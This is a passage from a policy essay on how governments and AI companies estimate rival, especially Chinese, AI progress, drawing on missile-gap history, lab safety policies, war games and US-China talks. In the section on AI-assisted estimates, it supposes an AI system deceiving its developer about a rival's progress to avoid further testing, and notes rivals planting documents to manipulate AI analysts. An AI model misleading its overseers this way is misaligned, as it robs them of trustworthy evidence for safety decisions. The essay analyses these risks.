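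Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated foreign threats, though they accept that some of the people involved believe what they say. During the missile gap, the Air Force produced numbers that other agencies could dispute and photographs could eventually disprove. The lobbyists' statements, by contrast, contain no estimate of Chinese progress, so better measurement would not directly contradict them.

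Military leaders can use the race to justify faster purchases. According to Arbel and Tokson, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the armed forces to bring AI into a variety of systems on the grounds that "speed wins". Such orders create work for AI companies, which gives them a motive to talk up the threat, but this doesn't prove that any of them misled the Pentagon to win a contract.

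Nvidia could gain or lose from high estimates of China's progress. A high estimate of Huawei's chips would help Nvidia argue that export controls only send its Chinese customers to a competitor, but a high estimate of China's AI models could lead to tighter controls and reduce Nvidia's sales. Huawei gains when Chinese officials fear that American supplies will stop. These incentives are inferred from what the companies sell, not from anything they have said.

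Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument often heard in the industry that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson has heard many people defend American strategy this way just after admitting that they were not experts on China. People who want to slow AI down also have a reason to estimate China's progress as low and to believe that China would agree to a slowdown, and they should have to show equally good evidence.

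### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy for handling the most serious risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

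Anthropic's reason for changing its commitments was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company was therefore acting on a forecast about its rivals, not responding to a careless one that had already overtaken it. The passage is about frontier developers in general and does not single out China.

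In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides its rivals. It said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not enough to show that the risk was high. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that no company could achieve some protections alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

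One executive put more weight on competition, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and had pushed for it for about a year, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that earlier versions of the policy had already left room for the change if rivals made no similar commitments. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

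An appendix to the new policy makes delay depend on how far ahead Anthropic believes it is. It applies when the company has, or is about to have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research. If the company also has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe. The promise lasts until the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

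Suppose Anthropic builds such a model and its nearest rival is a year behind. With clear evidence of that, the company must delay if it can't make the case for safety. But if it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some rival is only three months behind, it hardly has clear evidence, and the promise doesn't apply. This could happen even if Anthropic didn't overestimate its rivals, because developers are usually unsure about one another's unreleased work.

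Anthropic's second promise is to match its close competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Neither promise covers a close competitor that is careless or whose precautions are unknown. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, keeps that statement, which allows a pause but doesn't require one.

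OpenAI had allowed for a similar adjustment a year earlier, saying in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

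An imagined rival is less likely to trigger OpenAI's condition than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's depends on a system that someone has released and others can examine, while Anthropic's depends on what a rival will soon have. The drawback is that OpenAI could relax its safeguards just when a dangerous system has appeared, although its four conditions are meant to keep that from adding to the danger.

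Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* states the premise behind both policies, that some protections would reduce the risk to society only if all the relevant organisations adopted them. This is true when any one developer could cause the harm. But if each developer waits for the others to adopt a protection, they can all use this premise as an excuse for not adopting it.

Hegseth gave the clearest official statement of the trade between safety and speed, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Trump had already cancelled an order by President Biden that required AI companies to report basic safety information. Arbel and Tokson treat the race with China as central to this deregulation, but some of its motives had little to do with China. The AI Action Plan, for example, called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity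 from federal safety guidance.

### How AI differs from bombs and missiles

Estimates of Chinese AI rest on much better evidence about capability than the earlier estimates did, but on similarly thin evidence about intention.

| | German bomb | Soviet ICBMs | Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could examine | Scientific papers and travellers' reports | Missile tests, then photographs | Many of the best models |
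| What stayed hidden | The size of the project | How many missiles the state had ordered | Unreleased models and the government's long-term aims |
| Who did the work | A few research groups | A state programme | Many competing companies, with state support |
| What analysts could count | Ore, factories and power plants | Launchers | Chips and test scores, but no agreed unit of progress |

The number of Chinese companies makes a secret national programme harder to organise and hide, because many people would have to change what they were doing. But it also creates a new way to overestimate China's progress. Suppose six Chinese companies are all six months behind, and each estimate of a company's lag is independently equally likely to be two months too high or two months too low. The chance that at least one company will appear to be only four months behind is 63 in 64. An analyst who always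 reports the company that looks closest will nearly always make China look closer than it is, even though no single estimate is biased.

Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could look at the same evidence about AI and reach different conclusions about who is stronger. In a crisis, both might then expect to win.

### Forty-three rounds of Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as leading AI companies while they develop increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three main facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

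Teams could act in secret, and most did. They spied on one another, and some signed agreements to slow down and then broke them. Players who thought they were ahead often found near the end that a rival had stolen their model or methods. They had underestimated the rival because they judged it by its own research and not by what it could steal from them.

Hidden strength also made the games less stable. The facilitators observed that building up armies and conventional weapons could destabilize the games less than building up hacking power, perhaps because everyone could see the armies. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Knowing the true gap gave that side more reason to attack, so accurate information did not always calm the players.

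No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players had spent much of the game warning others about the risks. When players paused earlier, before reaching the most powerful systems, the outcome was often better.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that people with only public information probably had "a limited or flawed perception" of what was happening in AI research, which had become much more secretive. This is the best-known remark about flawed perceptions, but it was a comment on real research, not a result of the games. The games did not measure how far players' beliefs about their rivals differed from the truth.

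The facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so the other lessons rest mainly on their memories. The rules also encouraged racing, because the designers deliberately made technology advance quickly and the game was implicitly zero-sum.

Teams playing the Chinese government tended to take safety at least as seriously as the American teams did, and acted more consistently. This portrayal of China should be treated with particular caution, because most players came from the United States and Europe and were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Their choices are evidence of how Westerners imagine China, and mirror-imaging also starts from how people imagine a rival.

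### When AI systems help to make the estimate

AI systems may soon help to write the estimates of a rival's AI that officials receive, which could improve those estimates. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement, and might help to monitor arms control agreements. A system that could read every Chinese technical paper and procurement notice would have more evidence than the Americans who guessed at Germany's progress in 1942.

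AI could also repeat old mistakes more convincingly. The political scientist James Johnson, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, warns that AI systems trained partly on human data will absorb the biases of the states and designers behind them. A model trained on thousands of American articles about a race with China might treat the race as an established fact. Another scholar, Kenneth Payne, suggests that an AI system that assumed leaders always act rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

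If several agencies used the same AI system, its errors would be harder to notice. Suppose five agencies study a rival independently and each has a one-in-five chance of wrongly reporting a crash programme. The chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If all five instead repeat the conclusion of one AI system with the same error rate, the chance is one in five, but an official would still see five agencies in agreement.

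A rival could also deceive the system. Frontier models remain vulnerable to manipulation, so a government that wanted to look stronger or weaker than it was could plant documents for them to find. Officials would be least able to check for this in a crisis, when they have too much material and too little time.

The most speculative danger is that the AI system itself has a reason to mislead. Anthropic's policy says that if AI systems do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and are good at deception, analysts should allow for the possibility that these systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Anthropic was writing about evidence on the safety of its own models, but its promise to delay also depends on evidence about its competitors. A system that wanted to avoid further testing could try to convince the company that a rival was about to catch up, instead of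 falsifying its own test results.

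## What better estimation would change

The more likely a search is to find a programme if there is one, the more a government should be reassured when it finds nothing. Vannevar Bush's failure to find German uranium plants in 1942 was weak evidence that none existed, because Germany could have run them unnoticed. The failure to find more than a few Soviet missile sites in 1961 was strong evidence against a large force, which would have been hard to miss.

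### What an empty search proves

Suppose analysts think there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden programme. They search half of the area where it could be and find nothing. If such a programme would have ten sites, each equally likely to be in either half, the search would miss all ten only once in 1,024 times.

In 10,000 situations like this one, 6,000 would have a programme, and the search would miss it completely in about six of them. The search would also find nothing in the 4,000 situations without a programme. Of the roughly 4,006 situations in which the search finds nothing, only six have a programme, so the analysts' belief that there is one should fall from 60 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. If a programme would have only two sites, the search would miss both in 1,500 of the 6,000 cases, and the belief should fall only to 27 per cent.

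The table adds some less convenient assumptions.

| What a programme would look like | Chance of finding nothing | Belief after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sites, placed at random | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Ten sites, but analysts recognise only half of those they see | 6% | 8% |
| Ten sites, with a one-in-five chance that the rival put them all in the unexamined half | 20% | 23% |
| Two sites, placed at random | 25% | 27% |
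| One site | 50% | 43% |
| Nothing that looks unusual | 100% | 60% |

Deliberate hiding makes a great difference to the estimate even when fairly unlikely. More pictures of the same half would not help against it, but an unexpected look at the other half would. An analyst who is certain that the rival always hides perfectly will stay at 60 per cent whatever the search finds, which is close to how the US Air Force reasoned in 1961.

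A large AI data centre has cooling equipment and heavy power lines, so a programme that needed several new ones would resemble the ten-site case. A new algorithm would resemble the case in the last row of the table, because a few researchers could develop it on computers they already have. A search could therefore show that a rival was not building much more computing capacity, but it could not rule out that the rival had found a way to need less.

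Finding a data centre doesn't show what it is used for. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, compares AI with uranium. Inspectors can tell power station fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but at a data centre they would find no physical trace of which computations the chips had performed.

### Signs of a rival AI programme

*Are you really in a race?* suggests several other kinds of evidence, including the location and use of computing power, researchers who "go dark", government spending and espionage, though each can mislead.

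An analyst can estimate how much computation a rival can do from its chips and electricity. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes monitoring data centres through power-grid records, and tracking how well export controls work and how many chips smugglers get past them. The analyst may still miss smuggled or rented chips, or may wrongly assume that every chip is training new models, when companies also need chips to serve their customers. If a company uses only 30 per cent of its chips for research and training, that assumption overstates its effort more than threefold. Even a perfect count of chips would leave out efficiency, which Epoch AI describes as the main way for developers with little computing power to keep up.

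Researchers who stop publishing may have joined a secret project. Georgii Flerov correctly inferred the Manhattan Project from the silence of American physicists, but AI researchers may also stop publishing because their companies want to protect trade secrets. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret state programme at 10 per cent. If researchers would fall silent in 80 per cent of cases with such a programme and in 40 per cent of cases without one, their silence should raise the estimate only to about 18 per cent. A careful government could also try to hide a programme by telling its scientists to keep publishing minor results.

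Analysts can also track where researchers live. *Are you really in a race?* cites research finding that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay and that they generally did. If many of them suddenly went home, that would deserve attention, though better pay or stricter American visa rules could explain it too.

A rival's spending shows its priorities. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of America's GDP. A project that took the same share of China's would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than the $18 billion that Alibaba plans to invest. A government could hide such a sum by spreading it among company investments, loans to chip factories and military research. American officials hid the Manhattan Project's budget from most of Congress. Published totals can also exaggerate an effort if local governments relabel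 ordinary industrial subsidies as spending on AI.

Outside tests measure capability most directly, at least for models that testers can use. AI Futures Project's *why america wins* points out that people can also learn a lot about an AI system by talking to it and reading its papers and documentation. Companies also hire their competitors' leading researchers and question them about technical secrets. But a developer could look weaker than it is by keeping its best model private, or stronger by training a model to do well on the tests.

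Analysts usually need spies or intercepted messages to learn what a government has decided, but these are also the easiest sources for a rival to control. The FBI controlled the agent whom German intelligence asked about American reactors in 1945, so it could choose what Germany heard. Even an honest spy in one Chinese company might know nothing about the plans of other companies or the government.

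A rival that checks several kinds of source is harder to fool. Khrushchev could claim to be mass-producing missiles, but he could not make launching sites appear in photographs. A government that wanted to fake an enormous AI project would have to build data centres and fill them with working chips, which would cost nearly as much as a real project. To hide a real one, it would have to conceal the chips, the power, the people and the money together.

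Hiding a project also slows it down. AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if their government moved them to a military base and banned their phones. Scientists at Los Alamos accepted such conditions during the war, but Soviet spies got in anyway, so the conditions may not keep a project secret.

### An office to check on the rival

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of AGI, without saying whether it should. One proposal is that the project devote "significant intelligence resources" to assessing the true state of Chinese AI. A separate body, perhaps an office in the Department of Defense, would do this work and keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it kept strictly apart from the people building AGI, because they might exaggerate Chinese progress to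 justify going faster.

The history of the German bomb suggests that keeping estimators apart from developers can make their estimates worse. Leslie Groves's search succeeded largely because his staff also knew the American project. An intelligence office with no contact with AI developers might not recognise an important Chinese advance. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a different team, which would estimate the project's own risks, and cites a 1983 National Research Council report that raised the same difficulty. The council wanted a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them, but feared that using separate organisations would hamper communication. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers separate teams that meet weekly, and this arrangement might also suit an intelligence office.

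Making the office independent of the builders would not remove every reason to give a high estimate. The Department of Defense buys AI systems and, like the Air Force in the 1950s, could cite a strong rival to justify buying more. The office would also plan for crises, including one in which China reaches AGI first, and people who spend months planning for an event may start to think it more likely.

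Hastings-Woodhouse presents the office mainly as a safeguard against overestimates, and says that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI. The reaction to DeepSeek R1 fits that description, but the dismissive forecasts before it do not. If the office judged itself by how many false alarms it prevented, it would have a reason to overlook correct warnings.

### How to write the estimate

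Analysts can make an estimate more useful, even without new evidence, by giving separate figures for capability and intention. Suppose they think China would have a 90 per cent chance of matching the best American model within a year if it made this its highest priority, and a 20 per cent chance of having given it that priority. The chance of a successful Chinese crash programme is then 18 per cent. An official who hears only that China "could very probably" catch up within a year will imagine a figure much closer to 90 per cent.

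Estimates can also be scored for accuracy if analysts give numbers instead of phrases such as "serious possibility". A common method squares the error, so lower scores are better. If one analyst puts the chance of a Chinese crash programme at 90 per cent and another at 30, and there turns out to be none, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.09.

Recorded dissent gives officials a second opinion, but they can ignore it, as they did with the Army and Navy's low missile forecasts. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement from those that try to resolve it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, has a process for resolving disagreements. A three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the case, and the objector can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a representative could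 argue the case so the objector can stay anonymous. In 1961 such a panel could have asked the Air Force what evidence would lead it to lower its forecast.

Independent review has a mixed record. Laurence Hyland's panel correctly judged the pace of the Soviet missile programme in 1959, but Team B called the 1976 estimates too mild when the ICBM figures were already too high. Outsiders bring different assumptions, which may be worse, and whoever picks the panel can choose members for the assumptions they hold.

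Hyland's panel also had a forecast of how many missiles the Soviet Union would test by July 1959, so the shortfall gave it a definite reason to change its mind. Analysts of Chinese AI could likewise write down what they would expect to see within six months if China had a crash programme, and check on a set date. Without such a date, they can explain each missing sign separately and never lower the estimate.

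Some evidence shows that practices like these improve accuracy. In Miller's study of nuclear forecasts, the share of correct predictions rose from 49 per cent in 1957 and 1958 to 87 per cent in 1960 to 1966, as analysts repeatedly reassessed the same countries. This supports regular re-examination, but a researcher could not isolate a single cause of the improvement.

Forecasting tournaments provide better-controlled evidence. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services invited teams to predict world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the winning team, gave some volunteers about an hour of training in how to reason with probabilities. Over the following year these volunteers were roughly 10 per cent more accurate than untrained ones. Working in groups also helped. However, the forecasters usually learned within months whether they had been right, while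 analysts who estimate a secret AI programme may wait years to find out, or never do.

Access to secrets may make forecasts worse. A reader of *Are you really in a race?* mentions a theory that intelligence analysts did poorly in forecasting tournaments partly because people trust information more when it is secret. If so, an agency should sometimes ask people who have seen only public evidence to make the same estimate, and look into any large difference between the two.

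### Would slowing down lose the lead?

A better estimate matters only if it could change someone's decision. The clearest test in 2026 was the argument over "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing development of the most capable models. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, the heads of several AI companies began calling for this in September, after a leading researcher resigned from Anthropic.

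Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The objections were mostly about China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, replied that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. President Trump also said that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

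Today's gap between American and Chinese AI does not show whether China would overtake a slower America, because a slowdown could change how fast China advances. *America First*, a newsletter article, points out that some people who fear this outcome also say that Chinese developers progress by copying American models. If so, slowing the American models might slow the Chinese ones too, without any treaty.

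The table compares the two possibilities for a six-month American lead, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. In the first row, China advances at that pace whatever the United States does. In the second, China can only reproduce what American developers did six months earlier.

| | United States at half pace for a year | United States stops for a year |
|---|---|---|
| China advances independently | Level | China six months ahead |
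| China can only copy | United States three months ahead | Level |

If China only copies American work, it can't overtake the United States, but it can catch up on the last six months of that work while the United States waits. China probably falls somewhere between the two rows, since its developers distil American models and also do original work. Estimates of its current lag, which ranged from two months to a year, can't show where it falls.

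Better evidence may come from the restrictions of autumn 2026. If Chinese models fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, Chinese developers depended on it heavily. But the United States tightened its rules on overseas chips in the same few months, which could also set them back. Analysts will need to compare companies that lost access to chips with those that mainly lost access to American models, though some, such as Z.ai, seem to have suffered from both.

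How precisely the lead must be estimated depends on the length of the pause. Suppose China's progress does not depend on America's, and the American lead is either three months or eight. After a complete stop of two months, the United States would still be ahead in both cases, by one month or by six. After a stop of six months, it would be three months behind in the first case and two months ahead in the second. Johnson's objection is therefore too broad unless the lead is very small or losing even a little of it would be dangerous.

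Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks months are the wrong measure of the American lead, because the main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI systems take over more of the research, computing power will let a country run more artificial researchers and experiments at once, and put more AI workers into the economy or the armed forces. A country that paused with this advantage could speed up again faster than its rival. Astral Codex Ten puts the ratio at ten to one and says it is growing.

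Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States could not. If nine American companies split the nine units equally, each would have one, the same as a single Chinese project. If three companies split them, each would have three times as much as the Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls, because a pause would give smugglers and Chinese chipmakers more time, an objection Parrack also takes up. To judge whether it could risk a pause, the government would therefore need to test models and also estimate chip supplies and the chance that China would pool its own.

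Chinese statements don't settle the matter. Experts quoted in Qi's article in the state newspaper *Global Times* said that both American camps wanted to hold China back. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao said that "development is paramount" and that concerns should not lead to restrictions that hinder it. This is good evidence that China would not simply follow an American slowdown, but weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence, because someone who cared only about factories and hospitals could have said the same.

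Some decisions would be the same whatever the estimate of a rival's progress. People who think the next generation of models is too dangerous to build would stop even if China were ahead. People who want AI for the economy or the armed forces would continue even if China gave up, much as McNamara kept ordering missiles after he stopped believing in the missile gap.

### What the two governments might tell each other

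In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China's State Council calls it AI. An analyst who took the American name literally could mistake talks about ordinary AI for evidence that both countries were building superintelligence.

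Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the summit that he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In November, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he said the two sides could exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The talks include no commitment to slow down.

If governments exchanged test methods, each would learn what the others worry about, and perhaps what they expect their models to do soon. They would learn little about how many chips another country has or what its leaders have decided. Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could be an obstacle, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

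The incident channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI system for an attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. As of mid-November, they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

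Sending a warning quickly should be easier than getting a government to send one at all. In 1959 the United States set up a system for urgent intelligence reports, which cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one within a year, according to a declassified account cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. But a government may hold back a warning because it could give away a secret. If China reported that an unreleased model had escaped its controls, it would also reveal to Washington that it had such a model. Silence on the channel will therefore be weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

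If the leader did pause, the channel could carry more useful information. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a US project that stopped because of an imminent danger should tell China, share evidence of the danger that China could verify, and seek a treaty. Otherwise China might not know about the pause, or might think it was a trick.

Rivals have worked together on measurement before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests. An equivalent for AI might be a chip that needs a licence to run, or one that cannot be connected to a very large cluster. RAND judged such chips possible in principle but several years away, while supporters of a more flexible design thought about 18 months of concerted work could produce good prototypes.

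### Evidence that governments cannot show

Using a secret source openly can destroy it. If the United States published a stolen Chinese plan to prove that there was no crash programme, China would look for the leak and close it. If OpenAI and Anthropic explained exactly how they recognise distillation, the companies doing it would change their methods. Eisenhower faced the same problem in deciding whether to release the U-2 photographs.

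The problem is smaller for AI capability than it was for missiles, since anyone can test an open model or buy satellite pictures of a data centre. It remains for a rival's intentions, because the best evidence of those would come from spies. An American president who knew from a secret source that China had no crash programme might be able to publish good figures on Chinese models and chips, but not the source's report, which would matter most.

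A rival can also learn which signs analysts look for and manipulate them. If Chinese officials know that Americans watch for researchers who stop publishing, they can keep those researchers publishing. If they want to look stronger, perhaps to discourage export controls, they can announce projects they do not intend to fund. Accurate news can also do harm, because it may show two cautious rivals that they are nearly level. A government that expects deception can still test for it by keeping some of its indicators secret and checking whether they agree with the ones its rival knows about.
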